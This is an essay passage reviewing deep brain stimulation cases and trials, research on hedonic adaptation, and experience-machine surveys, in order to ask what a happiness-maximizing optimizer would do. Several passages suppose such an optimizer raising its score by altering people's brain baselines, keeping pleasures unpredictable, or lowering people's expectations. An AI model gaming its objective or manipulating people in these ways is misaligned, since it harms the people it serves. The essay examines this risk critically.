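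The next day the man said he felt fine but asked for a higher voltage because he wanted to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that people need room for natural mood changes and should be able to feel good events as good. The man gave in and went home, but soon stopped coming to check-ups.

Synofzik and his colleagues compared the device to a heart pacemaker, which patients don't calibrate for themselves. They didn't think raising someone's happiness this way was necessarily unethical. Their main objection was that nobody had shown it benefits the person, while the system and operation cost $70,000 to $120,000.

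This case is strong evidence that an electrode can quickly make a particular person feel extremely happy. The man described the feeling himself, and up to 4 volts his anxiety fell as his happiness rose. But he and Synofzik worked through the settings together, so his expectations may have influenced his ratings. He also spent too little time at 4 volts to show whether the feeling would last.

Other patients with electrodes in the same region describe a similar lift in mood. In *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD*, one patient says that switching on the device felt like suddenly being very much in love. Another felt happier and less anxious but also more indifferent. *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) reports that stimulating a nearby area during surgery made one patient both smile, on the side of the face opposite the stimulation, and feel euphoric.

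The lift in mood often seems brief. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* draws on interviews with 18 patients, seven of whom described periods of hypomania, a state of raised mood and energy milder than mania. These periods usually followed an increase in voltage and lasted about two days. Most of the seven enjoyed them and wished they had lasted longer, though two found them a bit too much. A clinician may have lowered the voltage, but if the mood faded while the voltage stayed the same, it faded much faster than in any of the worked examples in the formal argument.

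### Happiness without recovery

In 2007, the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys told a Dutch newspaper about a young woman who had received DBS for OCD. At one setting she suddenly felt very happy, although her compulsions were no better. She asked Denys to leave the device as it was. He refused and switched it off, telling her that his job was to relieve her complaints, not to make her happy.

The patient felt happy at a setting that left her compulsions untouched, so a device that adjusted itself to her mood ratings would have stopped searching there. Whether that setting made her better off depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist would say it did, at least while the feeling lasted, but an objective-list theorist would ask whether the compulsions still kept her from working or seeing friends.

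Denys's reason for refusing is weaker than it looks. Doctors already do things that cure no disease, such as cosmetic surgery, and refusing left the woman with the same compulsions and a worse mood. Denys also argued that the treatment had missed its goal because his team had not found settings that relieved her OCD. But if she understood her condition and the cause of her mood, she could reasonably have preferred to stay happy.

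### Elevated mood in Parkinson's disease

Doctors who use DBS for Parkinson's disease usually want to improve movement, so a change in mood is a side effect. *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease* reviews the records of 82 patients at a clinic in San Francisco, nine of whom (11%) developed elevated mood because of the stimulation. The review covers only patients who saw the clinic's psychiatrist, so the rate among all DBS patients could be quite different. *Disambiguating the Psychiatric Sequelae of Parkinson's Disease* cites an earlier review of 1,398 patients that found hypomania in 4% and depression in 8%.

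The San Francisco review describes five of the nine, all men with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure where the parts that help control movement are next to parts involved in emotion. A 73-year-old who had been calm and quiet became agitated and talkative about 15 minutes after his doctors raised one setting from 2.7 to 3.5 volts. When they tried the same setting two weeks later, he felt euphoric, crouched in a corner, grabbed an examiner's leg and waved his arms as if conducting an orchestra. Both times he recovered when they lowered the voltage.

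"Elevated mood" is a misleading name for some of these states. One man was irritable and punched his computer screen until it broke. Another slept little, spent 10 to 12 hours a day reading about Parkinson's disease online and believed he would solve it. High energy and grand plans can accompany happiness, but they are unreliable signs of bliss.

People also differ in how much stimulation it takes. Earlier studies linked mania to settings above 3 volts, but four of the five men had symptoms at lower amplitudes, in one case at 1 volt. All four had psychiatric risk factors, such as a history of compulsive gambling or relatives with bipolar disorder. In *Mood Response to Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus*, which tested 24 patients, stimulation on the left side of the brain improved mood more than stimulation on the right.

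The man who reacted at 1 volt became giddy and restless within hours. His doctors then raised the voltage slowly, and he eventually tolerated 2.9 volts at the same contact without the giddiness returning. The review suggests that he had habituated, although other patients' symptoms came back each time stimulation returned to the same contacts.

It can be hard to tell whether stimulation caused an episode. The man who crushed his glasses had a second episode a year later, with paranoia and outbursts of anger, but nobody had recently reprogrammed his device. He had lost his job, was suing his employer and had been drinking heavily. His mood began to improve before his doctors changed any settings, and they concluded that the stimulation was not the main cause.

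### Removing a burden or restoring pleasure

Researchers who treat depression with DBS disagree about what they are trying to change. The neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano first tried the treatment in 2003, stimulating an area of the cortex that is overactive in some depressed people. In the first operation, according to Nautilus, the electrode's lowest contact had no noticeable effect at 9 volts. At 6 volts on the next contact, half a millimetre higher, the patient reported a sudden great calm, which she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring after a long winter. The feeling vanished when the team switched off the current.

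Mayberg says she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. In her view, depression is an active source of mental pain, and treatment removes that pain without adding pleasure. Lasting improvement comes gradually and without euphoria. One patient with a history of alcohol problems went home and waited to feel intoxicated, until Mayberg explained there was nothing to wait for. She expects patients whose doctors stimulate the reward system to keep demanding more current.

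The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who worked at the University of Bonn, thinks the central symptom of depression is *anhedonia*, the inability to feel pleasure. Desire and enjoyment drive much of what people do, so he believes patients feel better only when these return. He and the surgeon Volker Coenen stimulate the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres in the reward system. Schläpfer says they have never seen hypomania in patients stimulated there, and that the worst effect of too much current is a tingling like the feeling from drinking too much coffee.

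Mayberg's account of her target has some support. *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant unipolar and bipolar depression* (2012) reports no hypomanic or manic episodes, even though some of the patients had bipolar disorder. Schläpfer's assurance is harder to reconcile with the Parkinson's cases, because Coenen himself has proposed that those patients' mood becomes elevated when current accidentally reaches the medial forebrain bundle. Dose or the exact fibres affected might explain the difference.

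Evidence on whether reward-system stimulation restores pleasure is mixed. Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg (2025), in *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression*, discuss a study of 34 patients with electrodes in that bundle or a connected pathway. Their mood, anhedonia and hopelessness improved before their anxiety and sleep did. But according to *Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, an early study of nucleus accumbens stimulation found no significant improvement on questions related to anhedonia.

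Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, stimulated the nucleus accumbens and an adjoining area in 26 patients in Shanghai. The patients' depression and anxiety scores fell substantially, but the gain in their ability to feel pleasure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A person can evidently become much less depressed without a clear increase in pleasure, which fits Mayberg's account better than Schläpfer's.

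Wang and colleagues also found a brain rhythm that tended to weaken as depression lifted. The correlation was 0.42, which is too low for the rhythm to be a reliable measure of mood. A device that adjusted itself only to weaken the rhythm could often do so without making the patient feel better.

### The sham-controlled depression trials

Patients who have just had brain surgery, and whose doctors see them often, may improve for reasons other than the current. A sham-controlled trial tests this by implanting the device in everyone but leaving it off in some patients, without telling them. The two largest early trials in severe, treatment-resistant depression gave similar results:

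| | Dougherty and colleagues (2015) | *Subcallosal cingulate* trial (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Ventral capsule and ventral striatum, near the reward system | Mayberg's target |
| Length of blinded phase | 16 weeks | 6 months |
| Response required | 50% lower depression score | 40% lower depression score |
| Response with stimulation | 3 of 15 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Response with sham | 2 of 14 (14%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |

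Dougherty, Rezai and colleagues then gave everyone in the earlier trial active stimulation (*A Randomized Sham-Controlled Trial of Deep Brain Stimulation*, 2015). Response rates at 12, 18 and 24 months were between 20% and 27%. They had planned to enrol 208 patients but enrolled only 30, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

*Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2017) reports the larger trial, which ended early after a planned check on whether it was likely to succeed. Its designers had expected a response in 40% of patients with stimulation and at most 18.5% with sham. A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference in response rates runs from about 13 percentage points in favour of sham to 20 in favour of stimulation. This range includes a modest benefit but just excludes the expected benefit of at least 21.5 points.

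Clinicians in this trial adjusted the stimulation much as a very simple optimizer would. They started at 4 milliamps. If a patient's depression score had fallen by less than 10% since the last rating, they raised the current to 6 and later to 8, and then added a second electrode contact. These increases did not reliably improve patients' scores.

Supporters of DBS reply that these trials were too short and rigid. In the 2017 trial, clinicians could not change the settings after the first ten weeks, and Figee and colleagues argue that the benefits develop slowly as the brain changes. They cite a meta-analysis in which about half of 275 patients were long-term responders. Wang and colleagues found that half of their patients responded in the unblinded part of their study. These results are encouraging in people who had been ill for years and had tried many treatments, but without a sham group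 they can't show how much of the improvement came from the current. Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg all report financial ties to companies that make DBS devices.

Delayed benefits also complicate the evidence for Schläpfer's target. According to *From lobotomy to connectomics*, a 2026 review, a randomized trial of the medial forebrain bundle found no difference between active and sham stimulation in the first two months, but high response rates later. TRANSCEND, a new trial of Mayberg's target, should provide a better test. Half of its patients will receive active stimulation and half sham for a year, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, which is taking part. The trial was still recruiting in June 2026, according to CenterWatch's *Treatment ResistAnt Depression Subcallosal CingulatE Network DBS (TRANSCEND)*. As of July 2025, no regulator had approved DBS for depression.

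These trials show that even skilled teams cannot yet reliably produce a lasting improvement in severely depressed people's mood, though nobody raised the current to try to induce euphoria.

### How reversible the effects are

Clinicians can turn a DBS device down or off, and surgeons can remove it. The 73-year-old in San Francisco recovered quickly when his doctors lowered the voltage. *Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment* describes an OCD patient who switched off his device to save the battery. He relapsed completely within 24 hours and improved again after switching it back on. His case shows that a benefit that has lasted for months can still depend on continued stimulation.

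Changing the stimulation doesn't always reverse its effects on mood. A few Parkinson's patients needed medication because their elevated mood continued after doctors changed the settings. The surgery itself can also affect mood. One study found more anger in patients whose surgeons had passed electrodes through the brain more times. Turning off the stimulation did not change their anger, which suggests that tissue damage was the cause.

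Focused ultrasound can alter these circuits without implanted electrodes. *Magnetic Resonance-Guided Focused Ultrasound Surgery for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorders* considers using it to destroy small areas of tissue in people with OCD. This use would give up the main safety advantage of DBS, because a clinician could not reduce or reverse the lesion if the patient became euphoric or indifferent.

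Being able to switch off the stimulator protects a patient only if someone is willing to do it. Denys's patient wanted the device left on, and in the Parkinson's cases, families sometimes recognized the problem while the patient felt productive.

### Consent under stimulation

If a person asks for more current during stimulation, the stimulation itself may be causing the request. It might have made them want more without making them enjoy it much, or made them too cheerful to take the risks seriously.

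However, a patient's request isn't invalid just because it was made under stimulation. In *Deep Brain Stimulation of Nucleus Accumbens Region in Alcoholism Affects Reward Processing*, Heldmann, Berding and colleagues (2012) found that a man with severe alcohol addiction chose more cautiously on a gambling task with the current on than with it off. Illness also affects judgement, so switching off the device doesn't necessarily reveal what a patient really wants. For someone with severe OCD, switching it off may bring back the anxiety that made clear thinking difficult.

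*Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) reviews 77 publications. Some consider whether a patient is still the same person after surgery as the one who consented to it. One woman with Tourette's syndrome preferred her new, "more normal" self, while her family worried about changes in her political and religious views. Critics reply that researchers have relied on a few studies and mistaken the difficulties of returning to ordinary life for changes of personality. Only two of the 77 publications were original articles with quantitative data, so the evidence can't establish how common such changes are.

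Of the two patients whose requests were refused, Denys's asked to keep a setting while it was making her happy, whereas the man in Tübingen asked for more stimulation when he was at 3 volts, with a roughly normal mood and a memory of how 4 volts had felt. His request is therefore harder to dismiss as a product of euphoria, though remembering a high can also cause craving.

A clinician could test a patient's request for a higher setting by asking again at different settings, after some time at each. If the patient wanted the higher setting both while on it and in an ordinary mood, there would be no conflict like the one between Bob before and after his conversion. The woman with the thalamic electrode would have failed this test because she kept reversing her decision. Passing it would make consent more credible, but would not establish that the higher setting was good for the patient. It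 also would not oblige a doctor to provide that setting, since consenting to a treatment does not create a right to receive it.

### Whether patients should set their own level

One argument for letting patients choose their own settings is that they have direct access to their mood, whereas few people can judge how a pacemaker should regulate their heart. A doctor who sets the voltage also has to decide how much happiness is normal, which medical training doesn't teach. Many patients already control their stimulators to some extent. At the clinic that treated the man who crushed his glasses, most patients can raise the stimulation by 0.1 to 0.2 volts a day to relieve movement symptoms, within a range the clinician sets, and can lower it as much as they need to.

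However, patients may not notice when the setting starts to harm them. The man who believed he would solve Parkinson's disease raised the amplitude after his doctors had lowered it, and his symptoms returned. Another man in San Francisco turned up his stimulation before exercise and became impulsive and irritable, with panic attacks on two occasions. Both men were adjusting a treatment for movement, so their cases aren't evidence that they craved euphoria. The case of the woman with the thalamic electrode is better evidence of that danger, but she had far more freedom to change the current than these clinics allow.

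The evidence supports giving patients some control in small steps, with a limit agreed in advance and someone close to them watching for changes. It doesn't support a general right to the happiest setting, because nobody has shown what months at that setting would do. Clinicians also can't use the same limit for everyone. The man who became giddy at 1 volt later tolerated almost three times as much, so even one person's limit may need to change.

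## Long-run studies of adaptation to good and bad fortune

Psychologists have tracked people's happiness for years after lottery wins, marriages and disabling injuries. Their results are relevant to one of the two scores compared in the formal argument, the score an optimizer can reach by improving people's circumstances without altering the people. If people get used to every improvement, that score stays low.

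In 1971, the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that people react briefly to good and bad events and then return to neutral, much as they stop noticing a smell. The idea became known as the *hedonic treadmill*. Later versions replaced the neutral point with a *set point*, the level of happiness each person tends to return to, which varies from person to person.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

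The most famous evidence for the treadmill comes from Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery, 22 other people from the same areas, and 29 people with paralysis from recent accidents. Everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 5, along with their enjoyment of everyday activities such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. The average ratings were:

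| Group | Past happiness | Present happiness | Expected future happiness | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners (22) | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| Controls (22) | 3.32 | 3.82 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims (29) | 4.41 | 2.96 | 4.32 | 3.48 |

The winners were only 0.18 points happier than the controls, which could easily be chance. They also enjoyed everyday activities less, perhaps because these seemed dull compared with winning. The accident victims' average was above the middle of the scale, and the researchers remarked that the victims seemed less unhappy than one might expect. An influential 1984 review by the psychologist Ed Diener went further, stating that lottery winners were no happier, and quadriplegics no less happy, than controls, as quoted in Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026).

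The statement about quadriplegics was wrong. *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) recalculated the difference and found that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around the average, and a gap of 0.75 SD means that the average control is happier than roughly three-quarters of the accident victims.

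The statement about lottery winners may also have been wrong, because 22 winners are too few to test it. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, put the average prize at $1.18 million in 2011 dollars. Given the margin of error in their estimate, such a prize could have left winners anywhere from about 0.4 SD less happy than the controls to 0.7 SD happier. The upper figure is nearly as large as the gap for the accident victims, so the study of 22 winners could not distinguish complete adaptation from a large and lasting gain.

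The main problem is that the researchers interviewed each person only once, so they could not observe a treadmill, which is a pattern over time. A bigger sample would not have solved this. They did ask about past happiness, but the accident victims rated theirs more than a point higher than the controls did, probably because the accident had made their old lives look better. Asking people about a misfortune can also affect their answers about the present. In a 2006 experiment by Smith, Schwarz and colleagues, patients with Parkinson's disease reported lower life satisfaction when the instructions presented the survey as a study of Parkinson's.

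### What panel studies changed

Panel studies avoid these problems by surveying the same large group of people every year, whatever happens to them. Some participants later marry, lose a job or become disabled, and researchers can compare their answers from before and after the event.

Diener had accepted the treadmill theory for years, but panel data led him and his colleagues to revise it. They argue that most people's baseline is positive, not neutral, and that baselines differ between people, partly because of temperament. They also argue that each person has several baselines, since pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction can move in different directions. Baselines can also change. Over 17 years, 24% of people in a German panel ended up significantly more or less satisfied than when they started, and 9% moved by about two standard deviations or more.

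Marriage fits the old theory best. On average, Germans who married became more satisfied for a short time and then returned to their earlier level. But some people remained well above their baseline for many years while others ended up below it, and the two groups roughly cancelled out in the average. People who had been less satisfied before the wedding tended to gain more in the long run. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover almost completely. Divorced people did not return to their earlier level.

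The evidence on disability is the most serious challenge to the hedonic treadmill theory. Richard Lucas followed 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Those with the most severe disabilities fell 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier life satisfaction, and Lucas found very little recovery. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, found more recovery, estimating that people regain about 30% to 50% of what they lose, depending on the severity of the disability.

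Some of Lucas's participants may have adapted without becoming more satisfied. *Replication Index* points out that many were older people whose health was still declining. A person who gets used to one limitation while acquiring another could report the same low satisfaction every year. A better test, according to *Replication Index*, is to compare people born with a mobility disability with people who acquired one later. People born with a disability were more satisfied, even than those who had acquired one decades earlier. One explanation is that people born with a disability form their idea of a good life around it, whereas the others have to revise an idea they already had.

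Unemployment also lowers satisfaction for as long as it lasts, but researchers disagree about whether people fully recover afterwards. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004) followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years and found that people who lost their jobs did not fully recover, on average, even after finding new ones. According to Replication Index, later studies with better controls did not find this lasting effect, and much of the original drop came from lost income. If so, the title is misleading, because losing a job worsens people's circumstances without changing their set point, and a new job largely repairs the damage.

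More recent work compares people who have been through an event with similar people who haven't. In *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?*, people who had lost a job were less satisfied than their matched controls, and the gap did not change significantly between 2018 and 2019. But the difference was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in satisfaction, and one year is a short time to look for recovery.

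### Lottery winners in Sweden

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini ran a much better test of what money does. They surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and received 3,362 responses, from people who had won a total of $277 million. Within each group they compared, chance alone determined how much each person won. In one lottery, for example, they matched each big winner with four players of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets that month but had not won a large prize. The invitation letter did not mention lotteries, so it gave winners no reason to think about their win while answering.

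The table gives the estimated effect of each $100,000 won, after tax:

| Measure | Effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.043 to 0.091 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.037 | 0.010 to 0.064 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.043 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | −0.018 to 0.044 |

These effects are small. If they grow in proportion to the prize, winning $500,000 raises life satisfaction by about 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Lindqvist and colleagues compared their results with German data and estimated that $100,000 improves long-run well-being about as much as shortening a daily commute by 25 to 40 minutes.

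But the gain in life satisfaction lasts. Among players who had won at least 11 years before the survey, the effect was, if anything, larger, at 0.058 SD per $100,000. Earlier work found that Swedish winners spend their money slowly, so most of them were still richer. The study rules out the strong claim that people adapt completely to wealth, but it cannot rule out an early surge in satisfaction that soon faded, because it included nobody who had won in the previous five years.

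### Satisfaction and feeling

The estimated effect on happiness was less than half the effect on life satisfaction, and the true effect could be zero. Life satisfaction is a judgement about one's life as a whole, and a person can judge their life more favourably without feeling any better from hour to hour. The Swedish mental health questionnaire comes closer to measuring feelings, because people report how often they have had certain good and bad experiences in the past two weeks. The happiness question mixes judgement with feeling, because people say how happy they are "all things considered". Neither records feelings as they happen, but a real-time reward for pleasure would be based on those feelings.

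Satisfaction and feeling can move in opposite directions. *The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing* (Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues, 2020) measured them separately across 18 life events among about 14,000 Australians between 2002 and 2016 (UTS, 2020). Medical Xpress (2020) reports that new parents were more satisfied but less happy, perhaps because they were short of sleep. An optimizer would therefore count the first months of parenthood as a gain if it scored satisfaction and as a loss if it scored feelings.

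The Australian results also support the hedonic treadmill more than Lucas's do, since well-being tended to return to its earlier level after almost every event, good or bad. The strongest evidence against complete adaptation comes from a few severe or lasting changes in circumstances, but most events in ordinary life are neither severe nor lasting.

People can keep benefiting from a change after their reported satisfaction with life has faded. In a randomized experiment that Replication Index describes, very poor families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay received prefabricated houses to replace shacks of cardboard and tin. Their satisfaction with their housing rose and stayed higher. Their satisfaction with their quality of life also rose, but this gain was gone within about 28 months. An optimizer that measured only satisfaction with quality of life would by then rate a solid house no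 higher than a shack. The families evidently still valued their houses, but they may not have thought of housing when asked about life in general.

### Why baselines differ

Part of the difference between people's baselines is genetic. Identical twins share virtually all their genes and fraternal twins about half, and identical twins are more alike in happiness, even when they grow up in separate homes. In a 1996 study of several thousand middle-aged twins in Minnesota, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen attributed 44% to 52% of the variation in well-being at any one time to genetic differences.

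"Happiness Is a Stochastic Phenomenon" (Lykken and Tellegen, 1996) estimated how much of the stable part of happiness is genetic. People's scores correlated at about 0.50 with their own scores roughly a decade later, and at about 0.40 with their identical twin's scores a decade later. A twin's earlier score therefore predicted a person's happiness 80% as well as the person's own earlier score did, which suggests that about 80% of the stable part is genetic. The estimate is based on a fairly small number of retested pairs, and it assumes that identical twins are alike because of their genes and not because people treat them alike.

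Lykken and Tellegen suggested that trying to become happier might be as futile as trying to become taller, a remark Lykken later took back. But average height rose considerably in many countries during the twentieth century as nutrition improved, even though height is highly heritable. Heritability describes why people differ under existing conditions and does not limit what a new diet, drug or device could do. A strong genetic influence may even point to biological mechanisms that somebody could alter.

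### A woman with little pain or anxiety

In 2019, Habib and colleagues described a Scottish woman in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* who is now the best-known example of an unusual baseline with an identified genetic basis. She came to their attention at 66, after a hand operation that hardly hurt her, though most people find it very painful. She had often burned or cut herself without feeling it. She also scored the lowest possible on a standard anxiety questionnaire and said she rarely felt fear, even in dangerous situations.

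Habib and colleagues found that the woman had two genetic variants affecting FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. The body makes anandamide, which acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. One variant is common and makes the enzyme less active. The other is a missing stretch of DNA near the FAAH gene, in a region the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained unusually high levels of anandamide.

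In a 2023 follow-up in *Brain*, Mikaeili and colleagues edited human cells in the region where the woman has the deletion. The FAAH gene became less active, which supports a causal link between the deletion and the enzyme. But in the woman's own skin cells, 797 genes were more active than in comparison cells and 348 were less active, including one that earlier research had linked to mood. If her calm is genetic, genes other than FAAH may contribute to it.

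Her case shows that a person can live an active life into old age with very little anxiety. Unlike the woman with the thalamic electrode, she was neither withdrawn nor compulsive. Her case doesn't show that the variants caused her temperament, because some people are calm without them and researchers found her through her unusual symptoms. Freedom from anxiety is also not the same as bliss. Her condition had a drawback too, since she had no warning pain from a badly worn hip until the joint needed replacing.

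It is even less clear that anyone could give an adult the same baseline, because her brain developed with variants she has had since conception. In a 2012 trial by Huggins and colleagues, a drug that almost completely blocked FAAH raised anandamide levels in people with knee arthritis but relieved their pain no better than a placebo. The trial tested pain, not mood, but its result is a reason not to assume that a drug can copy what a gene does over a lifetime.

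### Why adaptation makes the baseline a target

Adaptation limits how much an optimizer can gain by giving people treats. Suppose, for illustration, that a gift raises someone's happiness by 1 point in the first year and that the effect halves each year after that. The gift never adds more than 2 points in total, however long the person lives. Raising the person's baseline by just 0.1 points would add 4 points over 40 years. Any objective that adds up happiness over decades will therefore favour a small permanent change over a large temporary one. Adaptation gives people some protection from an optimizer that would fill their lives with crude pleasures, but it also makes altering the people themselves a more effective strategy.

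Adaptation offers only partial protection, because a machine could supply a new pleasure whenever the last one wore off, or interfere with adaptation itself. Diener and colleagues discuss theories that an event affects people for as long as it holds their attention, and that people stop attending to it once it is no longer new or they have explained it to themselves. These theories have not yet been rigorously tested, but if they are right, a machine could make pleasures last longer by keeping them unpredictable or mysterious. And if satisfaction depends on how life compares with a person's ideals, as Replication Index argues, persuading people to expect less would make them more satisfied without improving their lives.

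The same studies show that severe disability and long unemployment lower satisfaction for years, so preventing them would bring large and lasting gains. An optimizer could raise its score a great deal this way without altering anyone's brain. Diener and colleagues also cite exercises that made people happier for at least six months.

Adaptation is a problem for psychologists who want to help people, as it is for the optimizer. Diener and his colleagues conclude that effective interventions "must change people's baseline well-being", because people may adapt to anything less. They had in mind gratitude, better workplaces and public policy. A machine that scored only the result would not rank these above a drug or an edited gene, provided that the effect lasted.

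## The experience machine and surveys of who would enter it

The best-known argument that a person in lasting bliss would still be missing something comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*.

### A tank with electrodes

Nozick imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate someone's brain to produce any experience, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The person floats in a tank with electrodes attached and thinks the experiences are real. They choose two years of experiences from a large library, come out briefly to choose the next two years, and repeat this for life. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

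Nozick expected readers to refuse, and gave three reasons. People want to do things, and often want the experience of doing them only for that reason. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but in Nozick's view someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor cowardly, just an "indeterminate blob". Finally, the machine confines its user to a world that people have made and prevents contact with any deeper reality.

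Nozick then imagines two more machines to supply what the experience machine lacks. A "transformation machine" turns the user into the sort of person they want to be, and a "result machine" produces in the world any result the user would have produced. Nozick thinks people would still object, because these machines live our lives for us.

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick revised the thought experiment so that the user enters the machine for life and forgets having chosen to. He compared life in the machine with the best life a person could have outside it, since almost anyone might prefer the machine to a life of torture. In another example, without a machine, he suggested that few parents would wish their child a happy life in which the child's friends secretly sneer, the seemingly faithful partner is unfaithful and the family only pretends to be loving, even if the child never found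 out.

Engineered bliss doesn't have to involve a false world. The man in Tübingen knew that a stimulator was causing his happiness, so Nozick's complaint about illusion doesn't apply to him. But Nozick also wanted important emotions to be fitting responses to facts, and the man's happiness didn't meet that standard because it was a response to a voltage.

### From refusal to value

Nozick's target is hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter to well-being. A simple version of his argument is that most people would refuse the machine, so something besides experience must be good for them. But people can value the wrong things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people value wealth, yet someone who doesn't isn't necessarily mistaken.

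A more careful version, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out before criticizing it, argues from the best explanation:

1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life in reality.
2. Even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of that is that contact with reality is good for a person in itself.
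5. If hedonism were true, nothing except pleasure would be good for a person in itself. It is therefore reasonable to think hedonism false.

The first step is an assumption of the scenario. A survey can test the second, and surveys that vary the scenario can test the third. No survey can establish the fourth, which moves from what people care about to what is good for them. Nozick recognized this difference and held that contact with reality is important whether or not anyone desires it. A hedonist can reply that evolution and upbringing would have made people desire contact with reality even if it were not important in itself.

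### Surveys that change the story

For decades philosophers mostly relied on their own reactions and those of their students. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the original scenario to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of them refused. Professional philosophers answered similarly in PhilPeople's 2020 *Survey Results*, where 77% of 1,642 respondents accepted or leaned towards "no" when asked if they would enter. PhilPeople's *Editors' thoughts* later raises the possibility that the survey should have asked whether entering is rational, which is more relevant to the argument.

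De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked people whether they would leave an experience machine instead of whether they would enter one. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, participants imagined a man coming to their door, telling them that their whole life has been a computer program, and asking whether they want to be unplugged. De Brigard told one group nothing about their real life, a second that they were really in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had only 24 undergraduates, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

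Weijers suspected that this reversal replaced one bias with its opposite, since the familiar life was now the one in the machine. In the version he preferred, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened there, and he must now choose permanently between the machine and reality. Weijers asked 77 students which choice was best for Boris, telling them to ignore the effects on everyone else.

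In a 2018 study described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that changes how a person feels but not how they perceive the world.

In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tested how much willingness to enter a machine depends on other people. He asked 140 American online workers about a permanent place in a machine that offers enhanced simulations of everyone they like. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never have contact with them again, inside or outside a machine.

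| Survey | Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2014) | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| PhilPeople | Enter Nozick's machine (philosophers) | 13% |
| De Brigard | Stay inside, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay inside, real life is prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay inside, real life is wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers (2014) | Boris should choose the machine | 55% |
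| Hindriks and Douven | Enter a machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill | 53% |
| Weijers (2018) | Enter, with family and friends still in reality | 42% |
| Weijers (2018) | Enter, with family and friends in their own machines | 68% |

### How much refusal remains

Some people refuse because they worry that the machine will break down or that its pleasures will disappoint, although the scenario rules this out. About 34% of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons of this kind. Without them, roughly 44 of the remaining 57 students (77%) still refused, so open distrust accounts for only a small part of the result. But people are often wrong about why they made a choice, and distrust may have influenced students who gave a different reason. It can also be hard to say what counts as distrust. Weijers attributed remarks that the machine seemed "scary or unnatural" to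 an overactive imagination, but artificiality is one of Nozick's own objections.

*Status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference for things to stay as they are, seems to matter more. De Brigard argues that people are averse to abandoning the life they have known, whether or not it is real. His best evidence is the Monaco group, half of whom stayed even though leaving would have given them reality and a very pleasant life. This result is awkward for Nozick, but it doesn't help hedonists much either, since someone who cared only about pleasure had good reason to go to Monaco.

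The philosopher Basil Smith proposed a different explanation in 2011. He argued that people who leave the machine lose the friends and places they know, and that wanting to keep these is a reasonable preference, not a bias. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, accepts that this could explain De Brigard's results and his own. In the 2018 survey, refusal fell from 58% to 32% when respondents learned that their family and friends had gone.

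This result doesn't clearly favour either side. Weijers concludes that reality matters less than Nozick thought. But many people in the first group turned down enhanced copies of their families. If they wanted to be with their actual husbands, wives and friends, they wanted something that hedonism doesn't count as good in itself. The drop in refusals therefore suggests that people care less about reality in the abstract than about the particular real people in their lives.

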